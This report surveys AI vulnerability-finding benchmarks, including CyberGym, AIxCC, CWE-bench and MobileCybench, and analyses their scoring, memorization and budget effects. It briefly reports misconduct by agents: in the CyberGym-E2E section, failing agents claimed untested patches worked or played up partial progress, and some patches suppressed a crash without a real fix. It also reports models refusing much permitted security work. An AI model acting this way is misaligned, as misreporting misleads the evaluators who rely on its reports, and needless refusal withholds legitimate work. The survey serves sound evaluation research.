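In the first version of the CyberGym paper, from 2025, Wang and colleagues reported a top success rate of 11.9%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they put the top rate at about 20%. This figure is based on Claude Sonnet 4's score of 17.9% on the full set and GPT-5's score of 22.0% on a random subset of 300 tasks when set to reason at length. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 7.7%.

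Developers then began publishing CyberGym scores in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, each on a single attempt per task. *Ranked First on CyberGym*, by the security company TrendAI, reproduces part of the benchmark's leaderboard as of August 2026. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%, Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% and TrendAI's own system at 97.0%.

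These numbers aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues stopped each run after 100 actions, spent about $2 per task, and mostly turned extended reasoning off, so some of the jump from about 20% to 51% may come from more generous settings.

TrendAI's system scored 97% on CyberGym after 60 rounds of development on the benchmark. It combines seven models, but about 30% of its successes involved no language model. In those cases, a fuzzer started from inputs that had worked on related flaws and varied them until the program crashed. CyberGym takes 103 tasks from the GNU Binutils programming tools and 88 from Ghostscript, a program that interprets PostScript files, so solving one task can help a lot with others from the same project. Reusing that knowledge makes sense for a company that wants to find flaws, but it means the score no longer shows how well an agent does on an unfamiliar codebase.

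The published scores don't support TrendAI's conclusion that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. Anthropic's models alone improved by 32 points between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. TrendAI's main model, Opus 4.6, scored 67% by itself, so the system, the six other models and the 60 rounds together added 30 points.

In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security firm depthfirst argues that scores at this level are no longer informative. The firm examined tasks that agents had failed and found that some failures had little to do with ability. In some, the description, the patch and the stored answer disagreed. In others, the harness interfered or the agent triggered a different bug. The highest achievable score in practice is therefore below 100%, and depthfirst thinks the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark.

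NSFOCUS, another security vendor, reports a score of 95.02% on CyberGym. That is too far above 90% to be luck, because with 1,507 tasks, chance moves a score of 90% by only about 1.5 points in either direction. The NSFOCUS system is therefore probably better at CyberGym than one that scores 90%, but it is much less clear whether it is better at security work. The firm depthfirst sells security software and plans to publish its own evaluation method, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

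When models score near a benchmark's maximum, real differences between them can also be hidden. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives this as one reason people first judged GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview to be about equal, though Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits. Scores on many of the benchmarks in those early comparisons were nearly at the maximum.

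### Do the scores predict real finds?

Wang and colleagues also ran their Level 0 setting on current software, where the vulnerabilities were not known in advance. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both running in OpenHands, the latest versions of 431 projects with 1,748 entry points in total. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 7 separate zero-days by hand. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes and 22 zero-days. Both models found four of the same zero-days, so the combined total was 25.

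The researchers take this as a sign that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities". GPT-5 also led on reproduction, by 22.0% to 9.4%, so the two rankings agree. Its lead in zero-days is unlikely to be luck, because it found 18 that GPT-4.1 missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4.1 found. But with only two models, the rankings would agree half the time by chance. To establish that the scores predict real finds, someone would have to run perhaps ten models on the same projects, including several of the closely scored models at the top of the leaderboard.

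The experiment is more useful as a warning against treating a CyberGym score as a discovery rate. GPT-5 reproduced more than one in five of the flaws described to it, but it found only about one zero-day for every 80 entry points. Fuzzers had been running on many of these projects for years and had already caught the easier flaws. Nobody knows how many of the entry points led to a flaw.

### CyberGym-E2E: finding, proving and repairing

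Shi and colleagues, from largely the same group at Berkeley, built CyberGym-E2E to test agents on everything from finding a flaw to repairing it. The agent works in the environment where the project compiles, so it can change the program, rebuild it and try again, as a developer would. This was hard to arrange for old flaws because some came from systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, on which current agent software doesn't run. The researchers had to move each program to a newer system and check that the PoC still crashed the right version.

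They also used tests written by each project's developers to reject any patch that stops the crash by breaking the program. An AI agent located and built these tests, and a human expert checked that the tests ran properly and covered the repaired code.

The researchers dropped about half of the candidates because their commit messages were vague or mixed, which left roughly 1,400. Failed builds and PoCs that didn't work as expected reduced the number to about 1,200, and trouble building the test suites reduced it to about 800. The expert rejected 26% of the rest, which left 615 tasks. The researchers have since run the same process on more flaws and reached 920 tasks in 139 projects. The filtering probably favours projects with clear commit messages and good tests, whose code may be easier for an agent to work with than average code.

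The benchmark has two settings. In the patch-only setting, the agent gets the PoC and the crash report and only has to repair the code. In the end-to-end setting, it gets the codebase and the build environment. Four checks follow in order, and a task counts at each one only if it passed all the earlier ones:

1. The agent's PoC crashes the program.
2. With the agent's patch applied, the same PoC no longer crashes it.
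3. The project's own tests still pass.
4. The patch also stops the crash from the stored PoC, which suggests that the agent found the listed flaw and not another one.

Passing the first three counts as success, and the fourth is used for diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of the 920 tasks that passed. Each task had a limit of 90 minutes and $10, except in the last column.

| Result | GPT-5.4, Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | Opus 4.6, Claude Code | Opus 4.6, Claude Code, no $10 cap |
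|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-only setting: flaw repaired | 87.1 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| End to end: PoC crashes program | 67.9 | 47.4 | 39.7 | 66.3 |
| End to end: patch stops crash | 66.2 | 44.3 | 39.5 | 65.0 |
| End to end: tests pass (success) | 65.9 | 43.8 | 37.9 | 62.6 |
| End to end: listed flaw fixed | 22.2 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 26.2 |

When the agents had the PoC and the crash report, all three models repaired between 83% and 87% of the flaws. Without them, they repaired between 37.9% and 65.9%. Nearly all of the drop came before the first check. Once GPT-5.4 had a crash, it produced a working patch 97% of the time. Older models were worse at this. GPT-5.2-Codex produced a crash in 30.2% of the original 615 tasks but repaired the flaw in only 20.7%.

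Only about a third of GPT-5.4's successes fixed the flaw that the test was built on, and for the other models the share was under half (last row). An old version of a large program has many flaws, and the agents often found a different one. Shi and colleagues count these as valid, which is fair because the agent did find and repair a flaw, but finding any flaw is easier than finding a particular one. The success rates also count tasks rather than distinct flaws. The set has 92 tasks from Ghostscript, and a single easy flaw present in the versions used for 20 of them could count as 20 successes.

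For the same reason, GPT-5.4's 65.9% isn't comparable to GPT-4.1's 3.5% at Level 0 of CyberGym, where only the listed flaw counts. GPT-5.4's most comparable score is 22.2%, though that score also requires a working patch.

A patch can also pass every check without being a good repair. Shi and colleagues noticed that a small share of the patches only added a guard at the line where the sanitizer had reported the crash and left the underlying mistake unfixed.

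### What more time and money bought

Removing the $10 cap raised Opus 4.6's score from 37.9% to 62.6%. This effect is larger than most differences between models, so the cap complicates any ranking. Shi and colleagues studied budgets in more detail with the previous generation of models on the first 615 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. For Opus 4.5, they removed the cost cap in the three columns that vary the time.

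| Model | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | $1 | $2 | $5 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 13.9 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 19.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.3 | 15.3 | 20.7 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 14.5 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 17.4 | 22.6 |

Opus 4.5 costs much more per token than the others, and more than half of its runs hit the $10 cap. It came last at $1 and reached 34.1% without a cap. The researchers published no uncapped runs for the other three models. Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing after the first $5, so a higher cap would probably not have helped it much.

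Gemini 3 Pro gained 8.3 points from the second half hour and 1.8 from the third. Opus 4.5 gained 9.3 points and then 10.9, which contradicts Shi and colleagues' statement that extra time brought diminishing returns. Opus's success rate was still rising when the 90 minutes ran out, so its score of 34.1% is probably below what it could reach with more time.

The harness also affected the results. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 10.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands. Claude Code searched for the relevant lines, while OpenHands read whole files, which filled the model's context (the text it can consider at once).

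In another experiment, the researchers gave agents a second attempt at the tasks they had failed, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed. This raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 34.1% to 41.2% and Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%. The researchers credit the feedback and say that agents without it mostly repeat their mistakes. But they give no success rate for a second attempt without feedback, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from simply trying again.

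They also read 200 randomly chosen runs by Opus 4.5 and sorted the failures into three types, without saying how common each was. In the first, the agent reached the right region of code but couldn't trace the path from the input to the flaw, or lacked specialist knowledge, such as cryptography or processor emulation. In the second, the agent filled its context with long outputs or gave up after a few wrong guesses. In the third, it submitted arbitrary files without studying the code or learning from the results. Agents that failed sometimes claimed that a patch they had never tested worked, or emphasized the steps that had succeeded. An evaluator relying on the agents' own reports would have counted some of these runs as successes.

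### Flaws that fuzzers find

Both benchmarks take their flaws from OSS-Fuzz, so they contain only flaws that a fuzzer triggered and a sanitizer detected. Nearly half of CyberGym's tasks involve two kinds of error, reading past the end of a heap buffer and using uninitialized memory. Neither benchmark can include faulty login checks, or most web flaws or race conditions.

Both groups of researchers defend this choice by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which memory errors make up most serious vulnerabilities, and by pointing out that sanitizers provide a dependable way to confirm such errors. But the selection also leaves out memory errors that fuzzers miss, such as the FFmpeg flaw, so these benchmarks may understate what agents add to existing tools.

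Despite these limits, such tests can include many tasks, which makes their scores more precise. With 1,507 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. With 40 tasks, the size of several earlier security benchmarks, the margin is about 15 points. Actual scores are somewhat less precise than this because tasks from the same project resemble each other, and half of CyberGym-E2E's tasks come from ten projects. Wang and colleagues recalculated CyberGym's scores with every project weighted equally, and their conclusions held.

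### Could the model remember the answer?

A fixed vulnerability leaves traces on the internet, including the report, the developers' discussion and the repaired code, which may all end up in a model's training data. A model that has seen the repaired function may notice which line is missing from the old one, and would then have some of the information that agents are given at Level 3.

Both groups tested for this by comparing a model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. If memory helped much, the models should do worse on the newer flaws.

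| Model and benchmark | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CyberGym | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1, CyberGym | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, CyberGym | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini, CyberGym | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Opus 4.5, CyberGym-E2E | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Opus 4.5 without cost cap, CyberGym-E2E | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2, CyberGym-E2E | 21.7% | 13.0% |

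None of the differences is statistically significant, and both groups conclude that memorization has little effect. That seems right for most rows. But the success rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 were each about 40% lower on newer flaws, and the tests were too small to show whether this was chance. GPT-4.1 reproduced 8 of 142 newer flaws, which is consistent with anything from no drop to a drop of about eight points. Singling out these two rows of seven would be cherry-picking. At Level 0, GPT-4.1 triggered 5 of the same 142 flaws, or 3.5%, exactly its rate on the full set, but five successes are too few to show much either.

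Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic worry more about memorization. They tested Mythos Preview on zero-days partly because a model that reproduces a known vulnerability may have remembered it. The comparisons above don't rule out memorization in current models, because they cover models that mostly scored below 35%. The same check is no longer possible on CyberGym for newer models, since its latest flaw dates from April 2025 and the training data of Opus 4.5 already runs to May 2025. Shi and colleagues had to add newer flaws to make their comparison.

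An agent with internet access can look up a known flaw even if it doesn't remember it. Shi and colleagues forbid network access in their prompt and treat it as cheating, but an evaluator can also disconnect the machine. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) disconnects it and uses only OSS-Fuzz flaws from after the period CyberGym covers. In 60 tasks, the agent gets the code and the compiled program, but no description of the flaw, and must produce a file that crashes the version before the fix but not the one after it. In another 56, the agent gets a flaw's PoC and crash report and must repair the flaw.

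On 5 November 2026, the best overall score was 80.36%, for a model called Wonder. The top 20 entries were within nine points of each other, and 116 tasks are barely enough to separate scores that close. The overall score also averages the two kinds of task, so a model could rank high mainly because of its patches. The newer flaws will no longer be new to the next generation of models once those models train on them.

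Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, which affects the ranking a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36%, while a second entry for the same model, labelled "CVP", scored 74.58%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07%, behind dozens of smaller and cheaper models, and took only about four minutes per task, while most of the leading entries took more than ten. The ordinary versions of these models probably declined many of the tasks. The scores are still useful for judging what a released product will do for a customer, but an evaluator who wants to measure what the model is able to do has to report refusals separately or test a version without the restrictions.

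## Tests for vulnerabilities nobody has listed

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a large codebase contains, so an evaluator can count the ones an agent finds in an open-ended search but can't calculate a success rate. CyberGym and CyberBench avoid this problem by dividing by the number of flaws on a list.

Suppose a codebase has 40 vulnerabilities and the list used for scoring has ten of them. Agent A finds eight of the ten and nothing else. Agent B finds four of the ten and 16 others. Scored against the list, A gets 80% and B gets 40%, although A found a fifth of all the vulnerabilities and B found half. The score would be a fair estimate if the ten were a random sample of the 40, but lists over-represent the flaws that existing methods already find.

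*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to CyberGym. (This is a different group from the Shi and colleagues who built CyberGym-E2E.) The effect can be large, since in most of its successes in CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 repaired some other flaw.

Scoring against a list also distorts the count of false positives. If the evaluator treats every report outside the list as wrong, B's 16 extra finds become 16 false positives, and only 20% of its reports seem correct.

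### VulnGym and its list

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and four universities, tests agents on whole repositories with this kind of list. It uses 184 GitHub-reviewed security advisories for 23 popular projects. For each advisory, it records where outside data enters the program, where that data does damage, and the path between the two. Some flaws have several paths, so there are 408 in total. An agent gets credit for a path if it locates both ends to within five lines.

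Ji and colleagues call their main task end-to-end detection, but the agent receives the advisory's title and description, much as it does at Level 1 of CyberGym. The agent can read and search the code but not run it. The task therefore measures how well an agent traces a described flaw through a codebase, not how well it finds one without a description.

They ran three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, in three harnesses on the 31 advisories with the longest paths. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, located 7 of the 31 flaws (22.58%). The worst located two and the other seven located between three and five, so differences of only a few flaws determine the ranking.

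The 22.58% figure depends on the list, which is fair because the researchers had asked for those particular flaws. The precision figures are harder to defend as a measure of false alarms. In a separate task, agents were given the place where the damage happens and had to name every point from which outside data could reach it. At most 11.11% of their answers matched the list. But the hard set lists only 46 paths for its 31 advisories, and a web application may have many routes to one unsafe operation, so some of the unmatched answers could be correct. Somebody would have to check them to find out. The results on cost per run and on how often commands failed don't depend on the list.

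*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) requires the agent to name the vulnerable files in a whole repository without being told where to look. It also tests the agent on the patched version, which exposes false alarms just as FreeBSD's repaired function did. The agent still gets no credit for finding a flaw that isn't on the benchmark's list.

### Planting the flaws: the AI Cyber Challenge

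An evaluator who plants flaws in a codebase knows how many planted flaws there are to find, though the code may contain others. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used this design in the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2023–2025 competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. After the semifinal, DARPA (2024) reported that the systems had found 22 planted flaws, patched 15, and found one real bug in SQLite. Seven of the 42 teams went on to the final in August 2025.

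*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the final using the organisers' database and the teams' code. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of C or Java. They based most of the flaws on old vulnerabilities but wrote them by hand, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Of the 48 scored tasks, 16 covered a whole codebase. The other 32 covered a code change, and any planted flaw was inside that change. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and its system ran unattended for about 143 hours. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the systems had no internet access apart from approved models and what they needed to build themselves.

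Even when flaws are planted, the recorded total can be wrong. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA had first announced a total of 70, so the ceremony slides, which the runner-up, Trail of Bits, published as *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, put the share found at 77%. The rate later rose only because the organisers recounted the planted flaws.

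The 86% is also the combined result of seven systems. Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, found 28 flaws by itself, according to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. That is 44% of the planted total.

To estimate how much language models added, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the entry points that they knew led to planted flaws. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each entry point, and repeated this three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where many inputs must follow stricter formats. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 that it missed. In 15 of those 22 cases, the system was given a code change that showed roughly where to look. In the other seven, it searched a whole codebase. Seven is therefore a much better guide than 54 to how much end-to-end discovery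 the competition demonstrated. However, the comparison favours the fuzzer, which didn't have to choose its entry points, and the language models are now more than a year old.

The final scores are an even weaker measure of discovery. A PoC earned at most two points and a patch at most six, and a team could gain or lose up to seven depending on whether it linked its findings correctly. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, of which only 79.6 came from PoCs. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest PoC total, 70.1 points, but finished sixth because a software bug blocked most of its patches. Reliability affected the scores most. One task used Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Two leading systems stopped scoring around the time of that task, probably because they ran out of disk space.

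Planted flaws were also difficult to count. The organisers put five buffer overflows on different lines of one function in a program called shadowsocks. Several systems treated them as a single flaw reported five times and discarded the supposed duplicates. A maintainer might well have agreed, since the five overflows repeat the same mistake and some teams fixed them all with one patch.

Planted flaws may also differ from the ones programmers make by accident. A few in the final were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking contests. To reach another, a system had to work through AES encryption and Base64 encoding, and no team managed it. An agent that is good at such puzzles might still miss an accidental flaw like the two mismatched number sizes in FFmpeg.

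The organisers included some tasks with no planted flaws, to see what else the systems would find. All seven teams found at least one real flaw. DARPA counted 18 such flaws in 2025, while Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25 in ten projects. Again, nobody knows how many real flaws there were to find.

### Planting across many weakness types: CWE-bench

Most of the tests so far rely on crashes, so they measure little outside memory errors. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted flaws of 185 types from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the ways software can be insecure. Their 250 tasks cover eight programming languages and involve flaws such as faulty logins, weak cryptography and leaked secrets.

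Each task uses a real open-source repository with newly planted vulnerabilities of one type. The agent gets the code and a description of what the system does and whom it has to defend against. The researchers don't tell the agent what type of weakness to look for, where it is or how many places are vulnerable. The agent has one hour to repair the code, without internet access. A program then runs attacks that worked on the flawed version, along with tests of the software's normal behaviour. The agent passes if every attack fails and every test still succeeds.

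The researchers ran eleven models, with four attempts per task. The table shows the five highest scores and the lowest.

| Model | Passed on a single attempt | Passed at least once in four | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
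| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

With 250 tasks, chance can move a score near 67% by almost six points in either direction, so the top four are effectively tied. But they solved partly different tasks. Opus 5.5 solved 33 that Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. The best model also varies by class of weakness, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues take as a warning about benchmarks that cover only a few classes. They are probably right, although each of their ten classes has only 17 to 40 tasks, so some of this variation will be luck.

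The pass rate can understate the share of vulnerabilities an agent finds. In the researchers' example, several functions in a file server let a user read files outside the shared folder. An agent that finds and repairs all but one of these functions fails the task, just like an agent that finds none. An agent also fails if it finds every flaw but its patch breaks something. Because the task doesn't require a PoC, the score doesn't measure whether the agent could have proved what it found.

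This is also a fixed list, even though the researchers wrote it themselves. Every repository they chose had a publicly known vulnerability, and it may have others that nobody knows about. An agent that spends its hour repairing the unknown ones gets no credit.

Planting vulnerabilities makes memorization less of a problem. The researchers have published 100 tasks and kept 150 private, so no model can have trained on the private answers. If scores on the public tasks later rise well above scores on the private ones, training data is a likely reason. For now the scores are similar, with an average gap of 2.7 points. A model that remembers the original repository might still notice which lines have changed, a clue it wouldn't have with a natural vulnerability.

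CWE-bench and Vals AI's CyberBench both count refusals as failures, but GPT-6 Astra ranked far down on CyberBench and is within three points of the lead on CWE-bench. A request to audit and repair code may set off fewer refusals than a request for a file that crashes it. The published scores for both benchmarks don't separate refusals from other failures, so we can't tell from them whether this explains the difference.

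### Testing one necessary skill: SWE-Test

In their main test, Shi, Lin and colleagues measure whether an agent can build an input that makes a program execute a particular piece of code, instead of counting vulnerabilities. An agent needs this skill to trigger a flaw, and an evaluator can test it by itself, with a definite right answer.

Researchers ran a fuzzer on 16 open-source programs written in C or C++ until an input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached. (A branch is a point where the program takes one path or another, depending on a condition.) In each of the 60 tasks made this way, the agent gets the source code and the branch's location, but not the fuzzer's input, and must produce an input that takes that branch. The fuzzer's input proves that this is possible, and the evaluator only has to run the program to check the agent's answer.

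In one mode, the agent works from the source code without feedback. In the other, it can submit inputs and learn roughly how close each came. Seven models run in the Claude Code harness succeeded on average 19.3% of the time without feedback and 36.4% with it. Qwen3.8-Max did best, at 50.0% and 55.0%. GLM-5.1 went from 1.7% to 23.3%, so an evaluator who used only the first mode would have concluded that it could hardly do the task. The seven models came from four Chinese developers, so the results don't directly measure the models that lead most other security tests.

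The scoring also shows where runs failed. Of 420 runs with feedback, 104 never reached the function that contains the branch, 163 reached the function but not the branch, and 153 succeeded. Shi, Lin and colleagues conclude that satisfying the program's conditions is a bigger obstacle than navigation. That holds for this task, where the agent is given the branch's line number. In a real search, the agent would first have to decide which of many thousands of branches to examine, and none of the 60 tasks tests that decision.

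The second part of SWE-Test, called the Online Arena, comes closer to it. The researchers first fuzzed each of 11 programs for 72 hours, which used up the easy progress. They then gave an agent the resulting inputs and 12 hours to reach new code and look for bugs. The score is the gain in coverage, the share of the program that the inputs have executed:

gain = (final coverage − starting coverage) / (100 − starting coverage).

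An agent that raises coverage from 60% to 70% scores 0.25, because it covered 10 of the remaining 40 percentage points. The researchers average this score over four ways of measuring coverage. They confirmed the reported bugs by hand.

| Model | Average coverage gain | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 0.31 | 7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.30 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.28 | 2 |
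| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.25 | 0 |

Some models found the same bugs, so the 18 finds amount to 13 distinct bugs in six programs. Not all of these bugs are vulnerabilities, because the researchers accepted hangs, memory leaks and wrong results as well as crashes.

Across the five models, more coverage is associated with more bugs found, but the relationship mostly disappears within single programs. On CPython, the standard implementation of Python, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had by far the largest coverage gain, 0.33, but found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview gained 0.22 and found two. On SQLite, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had almost the same gain, but GLM-5.2 found two bugs and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found none.

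Shi, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their branch tasks are a proxy. Running a line of code doesn't necessarily trigger a flaw in it. They point out that fuzzers had run the faulty line in FFmpeg more than five million times without detecting the flaw, because no input had enough slices to trigger it. An agent could likewise be very good at reaching code without looking for what could go wrong there. I expect a low score to be more informative than a high one, since a model that can't reach a named branch will struggle to trigger a flaw behind it.

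### Writing the checks in advance: MobileCybench

A sanitizer can detect a flaw that nobody has listed, because it checks a general rule about memory. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to rules specific to one application, using checks called probes.

Home Assistant, for instance, is a home-automation system that can unlock the front door when its owner's phone arrives. Only Home Assistant's own app should be able to report the phone's location. The researchers wrote a probe that reads the stored location from the server after an agent's attack and reports a violation if the location has changed, so they didn't need to know how anyone might change it. One of the agents then found that the app accepted location messages from any other app on the phone, a vulnerability nobody had reported before. The probe detected it, and the vulnerability now has an entry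 in the public CVE catalogue.

The benchmark has 495 probes for 13 Android applications. An agent acts as either a malicious app on the victim's phone or a remote user with an ordinary account, and it gets the compiled app, with or without the source code. It has two hours to produce one attack. The evaluator replays that attack on a fresh copy of the system and then runs the probes. Because different flaws can trigger the same probe, the researchers also identify which flaw the agent used by replaying successful attacks on versions with and without a particular fix.

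Five agents each ran twice in each situation. With only the compiled app, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded as a malicious app on 7 of the 13 applications, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 6. As remote attackers, all five agents succeeded on the same 2 of 12. Access to source code raised the overall success rate only from 28.8% to 32.8%, but it led agents to several flaws they had otherwise missed.

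Building and running the benchmark turned up 23 new vulnerabilities, 12 of which maintainers have validated so far. All 124 successful runs set off probes written for the specific application. The generic probes, which look for things like crashes and leaked secrets, never fired in the setting where the researchers used them, so a test that relied on crashes alone would have counted none of these runs as successes.

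When no probe fires, the agent may have found nothing, or it may have broken a rule that nobody wrote down. To estimate how often the probes miss a real attack, the researchers replayed 24 attacks that they knew to work, and the probes caught 19. The probes probably catch a smaller share of attacks on unfamiliar flaws, because the researchers had found most of these 24 themselves. They had also used trial runs by agents to help decide which rules to write, so the probes may favour the kinds of flaw that those agents tend to find. False alarms seem rare, since no probe fired in any of 25 trials of an "attack" that did nothing.

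The probes took about 30 hours of the researchers' time per application, or nearly 400 hours in total, and they need upkeep as the applications change. Refusals also make the ranking of models hard to interpret. Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs and Opus 4.8 in 25.0%, even with special access for security work, while the researchers saw no refusals in the other agents' available transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol found 14 distinct vulnerabilities and Opus 5 found 10, but these counts don't show which model is better at finding them when it doesn't refuse.

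### Searching live software

The remaining option is to search current software and count the vulnerabilities that people confirm are real, without trying to establish how many exist in total. Wang and colleagues did this by running two models on the latest versions of 431 projects.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports about 200 unique crashes in the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines of code. More than 20 of the bugs have CVE numbers, and the researchers are still disclosing the rest. One bug went undetected through over four years of continuous fuzzing. It is a race condition between two parts of the networking code, and the fix changes one line.

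The same result could be counted as 200 or 20, because several crashes can come from one flaw, some crashes have no effect on security, and a CVE number may arrive months later or never. The same group also searched XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, but some of the bugs they found were already fixed in the version Apple ships, which is ahead of its public code. Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite a larger count from Mozilla, which credited Claude Mythos Preview with 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox, but none of these counts measures how many vulnerabilities are left.

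The counts also can't be compared with one another. In the Linux search, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 chose related pieces of code and directed a fuzzer towards them, so the count depends on the agent, the fuzzer and the people who designed the process. Another team with a different model, a bigger budget and an easier program might report twice as many. And once maintainers fix the flaws one model found, a second model searching the new version has fewer easy ones left to find.

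Having two agents search the same version gives a rough estimate of the total number of vulnerabilities. Suppose A confirms 20 vulnerabilities and B confirms 10, and 5 are the same. A found half of B's 10, so if the two searches are independent, A probably found about half of all the vulnerabilities, and the total is about 40. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. But agents' searches are not independent, because some flaws are easier for all of them to find. In MobileCybench, three vulnerabilities account for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Such easy flaws make the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 40 would be closer to a minimum.

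### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What it can tell an evaluator | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| List of known flaws (CyberGym, VulnGym) | How often an agent finds or traces those flaws | How many others it finds, or how many of its other reports are false |
| Planted flaws (AI Cyber Challenge, CWE-bench) | The share found or repaired out of a known number, with little risk of memorized answers | Whether it would do as well on natural flaws |
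| One necessary skill (SWE-Test) | Whether an agent can reach a given piece of code, and where it gets stuck | Whether it would choose that code or notice the flaw in it |
| Checks written in advance (MobileCybench) | Which security rules an agent can break, including through unknown flaws | Whether a silent result means that there was nothing to find |
| Live software | That an agent can find real, unknown vulnerabilities | The share found, or how it compares with an agent in another search |

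Planted flaws are the best basis for comparing how well two new models find memory errors in large C programs, since both models face the same known number of flaws and neither can have seen the answers. The evaluator should give the agents whole codebases rather than code changes, and require a PoC rather than a patch, so that skill at repair doesn't affect the result. The evaluator should list confirmed flaws that nobody planted in a separate column instead of counting them as mistakes by the agent. Running a plain fuzzer on the same programs also helps, because planted flaws that the fuzzer finds are little evidence of what the models add.

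Suppose an evaluator plants 100 flaws, and model A finds 60 while model B finds 50. If 38 of these are found by both, A alone finds 22 and B alone finds 12. Only these 34 flaws help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, the 34 would split between them like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 would happen about 12% of the time, which is too often to declare a winner. With 250 planted flaws and the same proportions, the split would be 55 to 30, and one at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time.

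The evaluator can then run both models on the current versions of, say, 20 real programs, with the same limits and before reporting anything to the maintainers. Suppose people confirm 12 vulnerabilities from A and seven from B, with four in common. A has found 12 of the 15 known so far and B seven, which is a fair comparison even though nobody knows the true total. A's lead of eight to three among the flaws that only one model found could easily be luck, so this search alone can't settle the question. But if B had come out well ahead, the evaluator would have reason to suspect that the 250 planted flaws were unlike real ones, and should look at what B found before trusting the results from them.

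## Choosing the agent software, the budget and the number of attempts

GPT-5 has at least three published scores on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues measured 22.0%. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reports about 30% with a plain agent, and about 53% after the firm rebuilt the harness, the software around the model. The three tests used different subsets of the tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large. A score depends on the model, the harness and the budget, so an evaluator should fix all three before the first run and publish them with the result.

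The record for an imaginary test might look like this:

| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting and date |
| Instructions | The full prompt, including any hint about the type of flaw |
| Tools | Command line, debugger and compiler with sanitizers, but no fuzzer |
| Internet access | None, apart from the connection to the model |
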